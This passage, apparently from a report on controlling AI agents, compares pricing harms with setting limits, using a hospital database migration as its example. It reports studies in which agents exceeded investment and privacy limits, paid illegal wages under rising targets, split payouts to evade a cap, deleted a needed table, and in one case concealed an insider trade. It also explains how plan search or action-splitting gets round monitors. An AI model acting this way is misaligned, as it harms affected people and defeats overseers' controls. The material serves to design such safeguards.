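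A more general result, usually credited to the economist Gérard Debreu, is that no single score of any kind can reproduce a strict ranking of harms that vary continuously. Razzaq and colleagues prove this for the costs of a robot's movements. Applied to deaths and money, their proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is such a score, and that lower is better. For each possible number of expected deaths, take one action with no outage cost and another with an outage cost of $1. The second action is worse, so its score is higher, and there is an interval between the two scores.
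2. Any action with more expected deaths is worse than both, whatever its outage cost. Its interval is therefore entirely above theirs, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains at least one fraction, such as 3/7. Each possible number of expected deaths can therefore have a fraction of its own.
4. A continuous scale has more numbers than there are fractions, so there are not enough fractions to go round. The score cannot exist.

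Intuitively, the score needs all its available values to record differences in deaths, which leaves none to record differences in money.

The proof fails if the harms are whole numbers with a known maximum M, and in that case suitable weights do exist:

score = (M + 1)² x₁ + (M + 1) x₂ + x₃

With M = 9, the score is 100x₁ + 10x₂ + x₃, so each harm is one digit of a three-digit number. An action with harms of 3, 0 and 0 scores 300, which is worse than 299, the highest score possible with a 2 on the first dimension.

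The hospital could use this method if it rounded expected deaths to, say, the nearest 0.001 and knew that all other losses together never exceed $10 million. A price slightly above $10 billion per death would then give the same order as a strict ranking with deaths first. This price is only a way to program the ranking, and no study of wages would support it.

Halder and colleagues first sort costs into grades, then combine the grades into one number, giving each rule its own group of binary digits. With decimal digits instead, and the grades from the hospital's severity table, route A scores 322, B 232 and C 213, so C is best.

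However, grades can reverse the original order. Routes B and C are both in grade 2 for deaths, so the next dimension decides between them. If money came second and records third, B would score 223 and C 231, and B would win despite having more expected deaths. In 10,000 simulated problems with eight ranked rules, Halder and colleagues found that finer grades brought the results closer to the exact ranking. But finer grades also let smaller differences decide the result, which is often what the operator wanted to avoid.

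### When a weighted sum preserves a veto

An operator may have several automatic checks on an agent, such as checks on permissions, spending and data. Combining their scores in a weighted sum may allow an action that one of the checks would stop. If each check scores the action from 0 to 1, where 0 means that it would stop the action, and the operator allows the action when the weighted sum reaches a pass mark, high scores on the other checks may outweigh a 0.

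*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) gives the exact condition for this. If a check gives an action a 0, the highest total the action can still reach is the sum of the other checks' weights. Every veto holds if the pass mark is above the largest of these sums, and otherwise at least one veto can fail.

With three checks of weight 1, an action that gets a 0 from one of them can score at most 2, so the pass mark must be above 2, such as 2.5, to preserve every veto. Unequal weights make this harder, because protecting the veto with the least weight requires the hospital to be very strict about everything else. Suppose it gives deaths a weight of 0.5, records 0.3 and money 0.2. An action that gets a 0 for money can still score 0.8, so the pass mark has to be above 0.8 to preserve that veto. But then an action with perfect scores for records and money fails if it gets 0.6 for deaths, because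 its total is exactly 0.8.

The condition also applies only to scores of exactly 0. With a pass mark of 0.81, an action that scores 0.05 for money and 1 for everything else will pass.

Besanson tested 264 combinations of weights and pass marks for a weighted sum of three checks, each with five possible responses. At least one check would hold the action in 98 of the 125 possible sets of responses. At the worst setting, the weighted sum let 48 of those 98 through.

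A safer method is to apply the strictest result from any check. In Besanson's system, a check can allow an action, correct its data, scale it down, send it to a person or block it, in increasing order of strictness. If the spending check allows an action but the data check sends it to a person, the action goes to a person. Besanson still considers weighted sums useful for choosing among actions that have passed every check.

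A check that changes an action can also invalidate an earlier check's approval. In one of Besanson's examples, an agent orders stock, and a check replaces a wrong unit cost with a trusted figure. This changes the quantity ordered and therefore the amount spent, which another check may already have approved. The solution is to run every check again on the final version. When two checks could both change an order, the sequence of the changes affected the result in 86 of 243 test cases, so the operator should set the sequence in advance.

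Combining checks also doesn't catch a harm that none of them covers, and leaving out a limit is as dangerous as leaving out a price. The hospital has no limit on injuries, so its limits would allow an action that injures a thousand patients without killing any.

### When a tiny difference decides everything

The most serious objection to a strict ranking is that a tiny difference on the top dimension outweighs any loss on the dimensions below it. If route C's outage cost $70 million, a hospital using a strict ranking would pay $69.9 million more per failure than on route B to avoid 0.001 expected deaths. At the official VSL, spending that money on other safety measures could prevent about five deaths, so a ranking that never trades lives for money can lead to more deaths.

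The lower dimensions also hardly ever matter, because two actions seldom have exactly the same number of expected deaths. Halder and colleagues give the example of two plans that score 3.005 and 3.006 on the most important rule, where lower is better. The first plan wins even if it scores 100 on the next rule and the other scores only 2.

The hospital would have to observe about 70,000 failures of each route to distinguish 0.004 from 0.005 expected deaths with reasonable confidence. Its figures are rough estimates, so the ranking of B and C could easily be wrong.

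One remedy is a probability floor, below which a risk counts as zero. If all three routes affect the same 2,000 patients, a failure on route A gives each patient a 10 in a million risk of death, compared with 2.5 in a million on B and 2 in a million on C. With a floor of 5 in a million, B and C tie on deaths. Route C still ranks first, but now for the much better reason that it exposes 115,000 fewer records.

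A floor on the risk to each person can exclude many expected deaths, because a risk of 1 in a million to each of 100 million people means 100 expected deaths. An agent could also take thousands of actions that each fall below the floor. The operator should therefore apply the floor to the total expected deaths from all the agent's actions over a period.

Another remedy is to treat actions as tied if they are within a certain tolerance of the best one. Razzaq and colleagues show that this works well with two dimensions, because the chosen action is worse than the best on the top dimension by no more than the tolerance. With three or more, it can fail badly. Suppose the tolerances are 0.002 expected deaths and 10,000 records, and the hospital has two new routes:

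| | Expected deaths | Records exposed | Outage cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route E | 0.004 | 30,000 | $50,000 |
| Route F | 0.005 | 5,000 | $10 million |

The two routes tie on deaths. Route F then sets the standard for records at 5,000. Route E is more than 10,000 above that, so the agent discards E and accepts a $10 million outage. A strict ranking would have chosen E, and so would a thresholded ranking with the hospital's limits. Fixed thresholds avoid this problem because they don't depend on which other options are available.

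A third remedy is to let the agent's preferences be incomplete, and leave two actions unranked if it has no good reason to prefer either. For example, it could rank B and C on deaths only if one is better under every plausible estimate, and otherwise ask a person. Benavoli and colleagues explain why this requires the agent to track its own uncertainty. They prove that an agent that learns a person's preferences will always accept supervision if the person is perfectly rational. But if the person sometimes makes mistakes, an agent that is too sure of what the person wants may stop asking, because it expects to choose better by itself.

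Benavoli and colleagues also identify a good use for a strict ranking, which is to make an agent obey an order to shut down however valuable its current task is. They show that ranking the order above the task achieves this. A strict ranking suits such orders better than it suits deaths because an agent either obeys or disobeys. All the actions that obey tie on obedience, so the agent can still choose the most useful of them.

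### Just under and just over a limit

Limits have the opposite weakness, because differences in harm count only when they cross the limit. If the limit is 50,000 exposed records, an action that exposes 50,000 is allowed and one that exposes 50,001 is refused, although the harm is practically the same. An action that exposes 500 records is treated as no better than one that exposes 50,000, so an agent with only limits has no reason to reduce harm further once it is within them.

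A route can also pass when it is close to every limit at once. Suppose a route D has 0.0095 expected deaths, 48,000 exposed records and an outage cost of $490,000. It is just within all three limits, so the hospital allows it. At $14.2 million a death and $5 a record, its total is $864,900, more than any of the three routes the hospital refuses. Route A exceeds one limit but totals only $684,000.

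Most people would probably agree that three harms close to their limits are worse than one, even if they reject the prices behind these totals. Separate limits don't account for this. The hospital could require approval for any action with two or more harms above 80% of their limits. This would catch route D without pricing any harm, though the 80% threshold is as arbitrary as any other.

The hospital's limits also don't account for how likely a failure is, because they cap the harm an action would do if it failed. They rule out an action with a one in a million chance of exposing 60,000 records, but allow one with a 50% chance of exposing 49,000. The expected number of exposed records is 0.06 for the first and 24,500 for the second. An operator can fix this by also limiting the expected harm, or by limiting the tail loss on each dimension, as Nagaraj and Lee propose.

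Sharp limits have practical advantages. Anyone can check whether an action exposes more than 50,000 records, and a manager under pressure can't argue that a large saving makes up for exceeding the limit. People also know in advance what the agent is not allowed to do. These are good reasons to accept a few odd results near the limit, provided it is set at a sensible level.

### When every option is refused

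Each of the three routes breaks at least one of the hospital's limits. Rejecting them all can lead to a better plan, so it doesn't necessarily mean the limits are too strict. Each route would meet every limit with one of the safeguards described earlier, such as a standby server on route C. An agent that picked the lowest total would have gone ahead with route A without looking for these improvements.

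The hospital should check all three limits again after adding a safeguard. For example, a standby server may need its own copy of the database. If that copy raised the number of records exposed on route C from 5,000 to 60,000, the route would meet the limit on outage costs but break the one on records.

If no safeguard is enough, refusing every action may not be safe either. Zhou and colleagues argue that a system should treat refusing, asking for confirmation and passing a decision to a person as actions, and weigh them alongside the others. If the hospital's old server is likely to fail and its failure could cause 0.03 expected deaths, leaving the database there exceeds the limit on deaths by more than route A does. The hospital then has no option that respects every limit, and it needs a rule for choosing which limit to break.

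Halder and colleagues describe such a rule for self-driving cars, as part of a sequence that an operator could copy:

1. Look for a plan that obeys every rule.
2. If there is none, try to repair a plan that comes close.
3. If that fails, find the plan that breaks the rules least, using the thresholded ranking.
4. Ask for approval of that plan, from a person or from an automatic verification system.
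5. Without approval, carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The car's rules, in order of priority, are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in its lane. The best plan is to cross the lane boundary, pass the vehicle and return. With a separate limit that forbids leaving the lane, the car would be stuck behind the vehicle.

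For the hospital, the third step selects route C if deaths come first. The agent should then show a person that A exceeds its limit by 0.01 expected deaths, B by 70,000 records and C by $200,000. That person has to compare deaths, records and money, which the limits were meant to avoid. But this happens only in difficult cases, and the person can look for facts that the table leaves out, such as whether the move could wait until the weekend.

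Some systems leave certain rules unranked. Halder and colleagues note that such a system can end up with several plans, none of which ranks above the others. A partial ranking may represent the hospital's values more accurately than a complete one, but the agent then needs a person to decide more often. If hundreds of actions a day need a person's decision, reviewers will have little time for each, so the operator should consider how many reviewers are available when setting its limits.

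## How an agent can exploit a single total

So far the hospital has judged routes that existed before anyone priced them. An agent that plans its own work can produce many plans and keep whichever fits under the cap, which makes pricing errors much more dangerous. Suppose every plan would do $1 million of harm, but the hospital estimates the harm at $500,000 for half the plans and $2 million for the other half. With a cap of $600,000, a single plan has a 50% chance of passing. An agent that tries ten plans has a 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9% chance of finding one that passes, and that plan will do $400,000 more harm than the cap is supposed to allow.

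This can happen without any bad intent on the agent's part. The agent is looking for a plan that finishes the job within the cap, and the plans with the lowest totals tend to be those whose harm the hospital has underestimated. Similarly, someone who accepts the lowest of ten builders' quotes may find that the builder forgot to include part of the work. If the hospital only measured plans, overestimates and underestimates might roughly cancel out over time, but they don't when an agent chooses plans by their totals.

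### Harm moves to whatever is cheapest

Suppose the hospital caps the harm from any one action at $100,000 and prices an exposed record at $1, the bottom of the plausible range. A plan that causes a $120,000 outage exceeds the cap. Another plan avoids the outage by keeping a temporary copy of the database where too many people can read it. This exposes 90,000 records, for a total of $90,000, so the plan passes. If the true harm is $50 a record, that plan does $4.5 million of harm, 37.5 times as much as the outage the cap prevented.

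The worst case is easy to calculate. Each dollar of the cap that goes on a harm permits (true price ÷ price used) dollars of real harm. An agent that happens to use the whole cap on the most underpriced harm therefore reaches

largest real harm = cap × largest value of (true price ÷ price used)

If records are underpriced by a factor of 50 and everything else is priced correctly, an agent held to a $100,000 total can do up to $100,000 × 50 = $5 million of actual harm. Better prices for deaths and outages wouldn't lower that figure, because it depends only on the most underpriced harm. If a harm has no price, there is no upper bound on the actual harm the agent can do.

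This is another reason to use high prices when counting harm against a cap. The hospital could also set a separate maximum for records and track how much each type of harm adds to the total. If records rise from 10% of charges one month to 80% the next while the total stays the same, either the work has changed or the agent has found a way to do it that incurs low charges. Chen's reserve capital system charges nothing for reading data, but it does keep a separate count of reads for privacy review.

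### An average can hide a rare harm

A total can also fail because it averages a rare, serious harm with many trivial ones. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in the fields of an agent's tool calls. A call that sends an email has fields for the recipient, the body and the attachments. When an agent answers a stranger's message, the stranger's text may reasonably influence the body but should never determine the recipient. A violation occurs when outside text changes a field against the user's wishes and the software lets the change through.

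Suppose an operator accepts violations in at most 1% of all fields. Let p be the share of fields in one category, such as recipients, and V the violation rate in that category. The overall rate is the sum of p × V over all categories. No term in that sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed the overall budget:

p × V ≤ budget, and therefore V ≤ budget ÷ p

In the tests, about 12% of fields named a target, such as a recipient or a bank account. A 1% overall violation budget therefore allows a violation rate of up to 1% ÷ 0.12 ≈ 8% in those fields. Out of 10,000 fields, 100 may fail, and all 100 could be among the 1,200 that name a target.

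The operator could guarantee a 1% rate for targets by cutting the overall budget to 0.12%. But software that measures only the overall rate can't distinguish violations in bank accounts from those in email text, so it would have to block far more work even if every bank account were safe.

One experiment came close to the worst case. Rahman and colleagues set an overall budget of 10% on a benchmark of attacks hidden in material that agents read. Only 2.9% of all fields had violations, yet every attacked target field failed. Giving risky fields more weight in the average didn't reliably help. With a 1% budget for targets, the weighted versions either exceeded it on some models or made the agent nearly useless on others.

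The proposed solution is to give each category its own budget and its own threshold for blocking a field. The next table compares this with other defences across six models. When a defence flags a field, the software can reject the whole call or restore the field to a value the user is known to want.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, rejecting calls | Tasks completed, restoring fields | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
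|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One overall budget | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| One fixed threshold for every field | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Separate budgets | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Separate budgets stopped every attack, but when the software rejected flagged calls, the agent completed only about a third as many tasks as with the fixed threshold. Restoring fields closed most of that gap. These completion rates come from recorded runs in which the agent could not try again after a block, so a live agent might complete more tasks. When the old thresholds were applied to new models and attacks, separate budgets met a 2% limit for targets in all eight new conditions, while the fixed threshold met it in 61% of cases on average.

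Separate budgets need data on each category. With n examples, the smallest budget the method can guarantee is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a 1% budget needs at least 99 examples. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in the data used to set the thresholds. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled them with the other high-risk fields, so the rate for credentials could be much higher than 1% even if the rate for the pool is 1%. A hospital would have the same problem with deaths, the harm it most wants to control and has seen least often.

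All of this concerns an average over fields, not a sum of money. Adding a thousand harmless reads to a plan lowers its average harm per action but doesn't change its total in dollars, so the hospital's total doesn't have this fault. The hospital would have the problem if it capped the average harm per action instead.

An agent can partly dilute the session risk that Xu and colleagues calculate for insurers by adding harmless calls, because the score is built from averages. In their example of a database migration, the probability of loss was about 13% with the worst fifth of the calls counted separately. With 90 more harmless reads, the worst fifth would have been 20 calls instead of two, and the probability would have fallen to about 5%, although the migration would have been just as dangerous. Counting a fixed number of the worst calls, regardless of the job's length, would largely fix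 this.

### Many small actions instead of a large one

An agent can also keep its total low by splitting a large action into many small ones. Chen tested this with a system that let an agent give customers up to $50 at a time without using any of its budget. The system blocked a $500 refund because it needed a reserve of 675 units and the budget was only 500. It allowed ten $50 coupons, which needed no reserve, although they also cost the company $500.

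The solution is to charge each action for what it adds to a running total. Let E be the exposure so far, such as the dollars paid out, and let Φ(E) be the total charge for that exposure. If an action raises the exposure from E₀ to E₁, its charge is

charge = Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀)

Chen's no-splitting theorem states that the total charge then depends only on where the exposure starts and ends, and not on how many steps it takes. To prove it, add up the charges for T actions in a row:

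[Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀)] + [Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁)] + … + [Φ(E_T) − Φ(E_T₋₁)] = Φ(E_T) − Φ(E₀)

Every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel and only the first and last values remain. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.

The total charge for the coupons is 1.5 units for every dollar above $50. The first coupon adds nothing, and each of the other nine adds 1.5 × 50 = 75 units. The total is 675 units, the same as the charge for a single $500 refund.

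Even when ten coupons carry the same total charge as one $500 refund, the budget doesn't limit them equally. With a budget of 500 units, the agent could still issue seven coupons for 450 units and pay out $350, whereas the system would have blocked the single refund. Chen therefore has the system calculate the charge for the whole bundle before it allows any part of it. That works if the agent proposes all ten coupons together. If the agent decides on them one at a time over a week, the system has no bundle to assess, and only the running total limits the damage.

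The theorem needs two assumptions. One is that the system can detect the exposure from each action and record it in the ledger before pricing the next. If two of the hospital's agents each expose 30,000 records at the same moment, the system may price each action as if the other had not happened.

The other assumption is that the loss depends on the accumulated exposure, not on the sequence of actions that produced it. This is often false for databases. Deleting an old backup and later a live database may do little harm if somebody makes a new backup in between, but doing both within a minute can destroy every copy of the data. The running total would be the same in both cases because the deletions are the same. The hospital would have to record whether a working backup exists and price each deletion accordingly.

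Agents can split a harm among themselves without anyone planning it. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a customer service department in which five agents, with roles such as billing and retention, dealt with the same customer in turn. An agent could pay out up to $20 without approval, but the company capped payouts at $40 per customer per quarter. In 47 of 60 runs, two or more agents together exceeded the $40 cap although every payment was within the $20 limit. This happened at least once with each of the ten models tested.

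The agents could have checked what the customer had already received. Under stronger pressure to perform, they checked less often and paid more. Ma and colleagues then used records of the failures to redesign the controls, and none of 20 new runs exceeded the cap. The retest used only one model, but it suggests that the controls were at fault at least as much as the agents.

### Which actions belong to the same account

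The no-splitting theorem applies only within one account, such as one company's refunds over one month. It gives no protection if an agent can start again from zero by opening a new session, handing part of the job to a helper agent or recording the action under another category.

Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives an example in which one company controls several merchant accounts and an agent issues their refunds. The first $100 refunded from each account is free, and every further dollar adds 50 cents to the charge. If the agent pays out $1,000 in ten parts of $100, each from a separate account, no part exceeds the free amount and the total charge is $0.

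Chen's remedy is aggregate settlement, which first adds up the exposure of all accounts under common control and then charges for the sum:

charge = Φ(E₁ + E₂ + … + E_K)

In the example, the combined charge is 50 cents for every dollar with no free allowance, so $1,000 costs $500. Dividing the $1,000 differently doesn't change the sum, so the charge stays the same. The combined schedule must never charge less than the separate accounts would have charged together. If the operator isn't sure the schedule meets this condition, they can calculate both amounts and use the larger one.

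The algebra is simple, but one of the definitions is hard to apply. Chen assumes that the system can tell which accounts are under common control, even if their owner relabels actions or works through related companies. An insurer may need audits and legal clauses to do this. A hospital that caps its own agents has a much easier task because it runs all of them. It mainly has to make sure that a new session or helper agent inherits the existing balance instead of getting a new one.

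Labels can go wrong within a single account too. In one of Chen's tests, a command to delete a database table came through a general-purpose tool. The system mistook it for an ordinary message to an outside party and reserved 230 units instead of 1,000, so the deletion fitted within a budget of 500. The corrected version uses fixed rules to work out what a command will do to the data, and prices that effect whatever the tool is called. It doesn't rely on a language model or the tool's own description for this, since either could repeat the mistake.

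### When the software cannot read an action

Agents sometimes produce tool calls that the software can't read, for example because a bracket is missing. The software rejects such a call, nothing happens, and a simple ledger records zero harm. In Chen's tests, the model Kimi-K2.5 had a failure rate of about 36%, while three other models had none. An operator that chose its model by the lowest recorded harm might choose the one worst at its job.

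An unreadable action is not evidence of safety, because it doesn't show what the agent was trying to do, and the agent may well try again with a call that works. The failure can also cause harm, since a patient who gets no reminder may miss a dose whether the agent deleted the reminder or failed to send it.

Counting failures as harmless also gives an operator a financial reason to prefer them if it has to pay for each action's risk. Let V be the value of a successful action, μ the average charge for it, C the cost of a failed one, and f the share of actions that fail. The operator's average profit per action is

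profit = (1 − f) × (V − μ) − f × C

A model that always fails makes μ − V − C more profit than one that never fails. The unreliable model is therefore more profitable whenever μ > V + C, meaning the charge it avoids is larger than the value it loses plus the cost of failing.

Chen estimated the charge μ at about 7,131 units from real runs and, in one illustration, assumed V = 1,350 and C = 500. The reliable model then loses about 5,781 units per action, while a model that always fails loses 500. A fee of about 5,281 units for each failure would remove the difference. With these numbers the operator would do better to use neither model, so they aren't a forecast of what companies will do. The charge is this large because it includes a safety margin, and it is about five times the real loss. A drawback of such high charges is that they make avoidance more rewarding.

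Some calls are readable but ambiguous. In Chen's example, a call could mean either a $400 refund, which requires a $200 reserve, or an emailed $400 invoice that can't be recalled, which requires a $400 reserve. The system reserves the larger amount and refers the call to a person. A hospital could use the same rule and treat every unclear command as the most harmful thing it could plausibly mean.

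### Do separate limits resist better?

Separate limits would have stopped the plan that replaced an outage with 90,000 exposed records, because the hospital allows only 50,000. But an agent can still use up every allowance at once. If faster or cheaper plans do a bit more harm of each kind, an agent that optimizes for speed or cost will tend toward plans that come close to every limit, as route D did earlier.

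The worst case under separate limits is the sum of each limit times its true price. If a record is worth $5, the hospital's limits of 0.01 expected deaths, 50,000 records and $500,000 in outage costs allow at most $142,000 + $250,000 + $500,000 = $892,000 in harm. The next table compares these limits with a single $892,000 cap that prices a record at $5, for different values of the true harm.

| True harm per record | Most harm under a single $892,000 cap | Most harm under the separate limits |
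|---|---|---|
| $5 | $892,000 | $892,000 |
| $50 | $8.92 million | $3.14 million |
| $1,000 | $178.4 million | $50.6 million |

If the price is right, the single total and the separate limits are equally strict in the worst case. If the price is too low, the separate limits permit about a third as much harm as the single total, because the agent can't use its allowance for outages to expose more records. They still permit $50.6 million of harm, which is a terrible result, because a limit based on the wrong price is also wrong.

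Neither rule helps with harm that the hospital doesn't measure, such as injuries. Adding limits may even make this worse. Each new limit rules out some plans whose harm the hospital can see, so a larger share of the remaining plans may do their harm elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy that shares the database. When an incident doesn't fit the hospital's list, the hospital should add a row for it and include that row in both the limits and the total.

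Separate limits also need running totals, since a limit of 50,000 records per action permits 500,000 in ten actions.

### How agents behave near a limit

All these faults depend on agents pressing against limits when they have a reason to. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) introduced a way to test this, with two versions of every task. In one, the user insists on a certain result, and in the other the user only mentions what depends on that result. An agent that breaks a rule in the second version isn't merely following orders. The healthcare tasks test whether agents compromise patient safety to do well in an audit.

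*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) makes a similar comparison. It tested eight models on 828 cases in simulated jobs such as managing investments and setting wages. The rules included numerical limits based on real regulations, and the software recorded violations without preventing them. Overall, models broke the rules in 8.5% to 40.6% of the actions they took. These rates exclude cases in which a model did nothing, rather than counting them as compliance.

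One experiment set a limit on how much of a portfolio could be in one risky investment. None of the eight models exceeded the limit when a user openly asked them to, but when they had only a target for returns, two exceeded it in over 90% of cases and two more in over 30%. Testing the models only by asking them to break the rule would have missed this problem.

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 rounds and raised the target every ten rounds. In the investment job, all eight models obeyed the limit for the first ten rounds. The target then rose above what any permitted trade could achieve, and the average violation rate jumped from zero to 87.5%. A control group whose target stayed the same never broke the limit. In the wage-setting job, the final target was below the legal minimum wage. Five models then paid illegal wages, and the other three never did.

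The comparison with the control group is good evidence that the target caused the violations. It also suggests that a hospital can't rely on a slow rise in minor breaches as a warning. It is safer to check, before setting a target, whether an agent can reach it within the limits. The newest model identified by version in the study is GPT-5.4, so later models may behave better. Three of the eight models already stayed within the wage limit, but none stayed within the investment limit.

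The eight models broke privacy rules in 17.7% to 41.7% of cases, and five of them violated privacy more often than any other category. The 41.7% rate came from GLM-5, which had the lowest violation rate overall. This is a bad sign for a monetary scale, because exposed records are also the hardest harm to price.

An agent can be under pressure even without a target to meet. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that agents met fewer of their constraints when tasks became longer or tools less reliable, even though nobody was trying to mislead them. Compliance fell more for explicit user requirements than for common-sense ones. A limit of 50,000 records is an explicit requirement, so a hospital shouldn't assume that an agent will still respect it at the end of a long, troublesome migration.

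*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that agents in tests openly gave reasons for violating company purchasing rules. By contrast, in an earlier experiment described in the same paper, GPT-4 made an illegal insider trade under pressure from a manager and then concealed its reasoning. If agents usually explain themselves, reading their explanations is an easy way to find out which limits they are running into.

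In *CoffeeBench* (2026), however, agents ran competing coffee businesses and tried to earn as much as possible. None of them traded with or messaged its rival, and the researchers saw no misconduct. Trying to maximise something is evidently not enough to make an agent break rules. The danger seems greatest when an agent cannot reach a fixed target by permitted means, or when its goal conflicts directly with a limit, as cutting labour costs does with a minimum wage.

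No agent in these experiments faced a cap on total harm that converted deaths, exposed records and outages into dollars, so the experiments don't directly test whether harm would shift toward the underpriced items. The prediction that it would is based on the arithmetic and on how agents behave near other kinds of limits.

The closest test is a live trial by Chen, in which three models worked on a real database under a reserve budget. It priced only damage to the database, not deaths, injuries or leaks. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clean up rows marked as out of date. With a budget of 500 units, the system prevented the loss in all 30 runs. With a budget of 6,500, enough to cover deleting the table, two models deleted it every time and the third did so in two of five runs.

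The low budget held whichever model was proposing the actions, which is encouraging for caps that software enforces from outside the agent. But after the first refusal, the agents made another 1.0 to 2.4 priced proposals on average, depending on the model and the task. If the software underprices one proposal in 20 badly enough to let it through, the chance that at least one passes rises from 5% with a single attempt to 14% with three independent attempts. An operator can reduce this risk by having a person review the job after the first or second refusal.

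## Choosing, combining and testing the rules

An operator can price some harms, set limits on others and veto a few actions outright, which is the same as setting a limit of zero.

### Four questions about each harm

| Question | Favours pricing | Favours a limit | Favours an outright veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the harm or make up for it? | Yes, for example by restoring a file or paying for lost business | No, but the risk to each person is small | No, and the action would probably kill someone or destroy the only copy of vital data |
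| Does the harm have a defensible price? | Yes, within a factor of two or three | Only a very wide range | No, and nobody can estimate how bad it could get |
| Who bears it? | The operator, or people who agreed to the risk | People who did not agree | People whom the operator has promised that it will never happen |
| How hard does the agent optimize against the score? | It picks from a few plans that people wrote | It writes many plans and keeps the cheapest | It could change the prices, labels or logs behind the score |

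Some evidence suggests that whether a harm can be undone should affect how an operator controls it. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents doing jobs of 20 actions each. Its system could have any action checked, try out a reversible change in an isolated copy, or ask a person to approve a serious irreversible one. With this system, about 7% of jobs included a seriously harmful failure. When the system could only use the ordinary check, with the same amount of computing, the share rose to 15.5%. That comparison also removes the two strongest safeguards, so it overstates the value of sorting actions by reversibility. But a system that had all the safeguards and assigned them only by how likely an action was to fail did almost as badly, at 14.8%. These percentages are not forecasts, because the simulation relies on assumptions about how well each safeguard works.

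A price is enough for the hospital's outage costs because they are already in dollars, they fall on the hospital, and later income can make up for them. For exposed records, the hospital should set a limit, because nobody can take back a leaked file, the plausible prices differ by a factor of 1,000, and the patients never agreed to the risk.

The answers conflict for deaths. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a defensible price for small risks, but a death is irreversible and the patients didn't choose the risk. The hospital can use both methods by limiting the risk an action may create and pricing any risk below that limit. It should also price exposed records below their limit, so that the agent still has a reason to expose fewer.

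Outright vetoes suit actions that are easy to recognise in advance and that the hospital can do without. The hospital might forbid the agent from deleting the last working backup, changing a patient's dose without a doctor, or editing the file that contains the prices.

The agent in the example chooses among three existing routes. If it wrote hundreds of plans itself, the hospital would have a reason to limit outage costs as well, because a search through many plans tends to pick one whose cost the hospital has underestimated.

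### Limits first, then money

These answers lead to a combined rule:

1. Block any action that would cause more than 0.01 expected deaths or expose more than 50,000 records if it failed.
2. Choose the remaining action with the lowest total in dollars, provided that the total is within the $1 million cap.

| | Expected deaths | Records exposed | Total if the move fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
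| Route A | **0.02** | 40,000 | $684,000 | Blocked |
| Route B | 0.005 | **120,000** | $771,000 | Blocked |
| Route C | 0.004 | 5,000 | $781,800 | Chosen |

Only route C remains, and its $781,800 total is under the cap. At the hospital's prices, a failure on C costs $97,800 more than a failure on A, which adds an expected $978 per move if the chance of failure is 1%. The hospital accepts this extra cost to avoid relying entirely on the prices it set for deaths and records.

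Route C would have failed the separate $500,000 limit on outage costs, so dropping that limit may look like a trick to get the route approved. The hospital can justify dropping it if it can absorb a $700,000 loss and is free to accept one for its patients' sake. If losing more than $500,000 would force it to close a ward, the hospital should keep the limit and refuse all three routes until it finds a safeguard such as a standby server.

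Zhou and colleagues describe the same two steps for AI systems in general and suggest how to test whether a single score would be enough without limits. The score should rank actions much as people would, rarely select one that breaks a constraint, and keep doing both in unusual situations. The hospital's ethics committee could rank the options in 50 past cases, including some chosen for being awkward, without seeing the totals. If the totals gave nearly the same rankings and never favoured an option the committee would forbid, the limits would add little.

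British safety regulators have long combined limits and prices in a similar way. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out this approach in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of sites with dangerous chemicals. If the risk to a person is intolerable, the site must reduce it "almost irrespective of cost". Below that level, the site compares the cost of each further safety measure with the money value of the harm it would prevent. In 2025 HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

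The comparison deliberately favours safety. A company can reject a measure as too expensive only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but its nuclear inspectors start from a cost-to-benefit ratio of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

Choosing route C over A costs the hospital $500,000 more per failure and prevents $402,200 of harm to patients, a ratio of 1.24. Choosing C over B costs $600,000 more and prevents $589,200 of harm, a ratio of 1.02. Both ratios are well below 2, so this approach would favour C even without the limits. However, HSE's factors are for health and safety, so applying them to privacy is questionable. If only avoided deaths count as a benefit, the ratio for C over A is 2.2, which is slightly too high to favour C.

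The hospital could try to get the same protection by setting very high prices instead of limits, but a penalty in a score doesn't guarantee that an agent stays within a budget. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) compared penalties with limits for controlling what agents spend on computing. In simulations, agents overspent in 91.5% of runs with a penalty set so that average spending would match the budget, and in no runs with a check that refused any action whose predicted cost didn't fit the remaining budget.

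### What a record would have to be worth

Since $5 a record is only an illustration, the hospital should work out the exact prices at which the cheapest route changes. Let p be the price of a record in dollars, and keep the VSL at $14.2 million. The totals per failure are:

A = 484,000 + 40,000p

B = 171,000 + 120,000p

C = 756,800 + 5,000p

The fixed part of each total is the cost of the deaths and the outage. Route B has the lowest fixed part but exposes the most records, so it is cheapest when p is low. Routes A and B cost the same when

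484,000 + 40,000p = 171,000 + 120,000p

313,000 = 80,000p

p ≈ 3.91

Routes A and C cost the same when

484,000 + 40,000p = 756,800 + 5,000p

35,000p = 272,800

p ≈ 7.79

Route B is therefore cheapest below about $3.91 a record, A between $3.91 and $7.79, and C above $7.79. (B and C cost the same at about $5.09, but A is cheaper than both at that price.)

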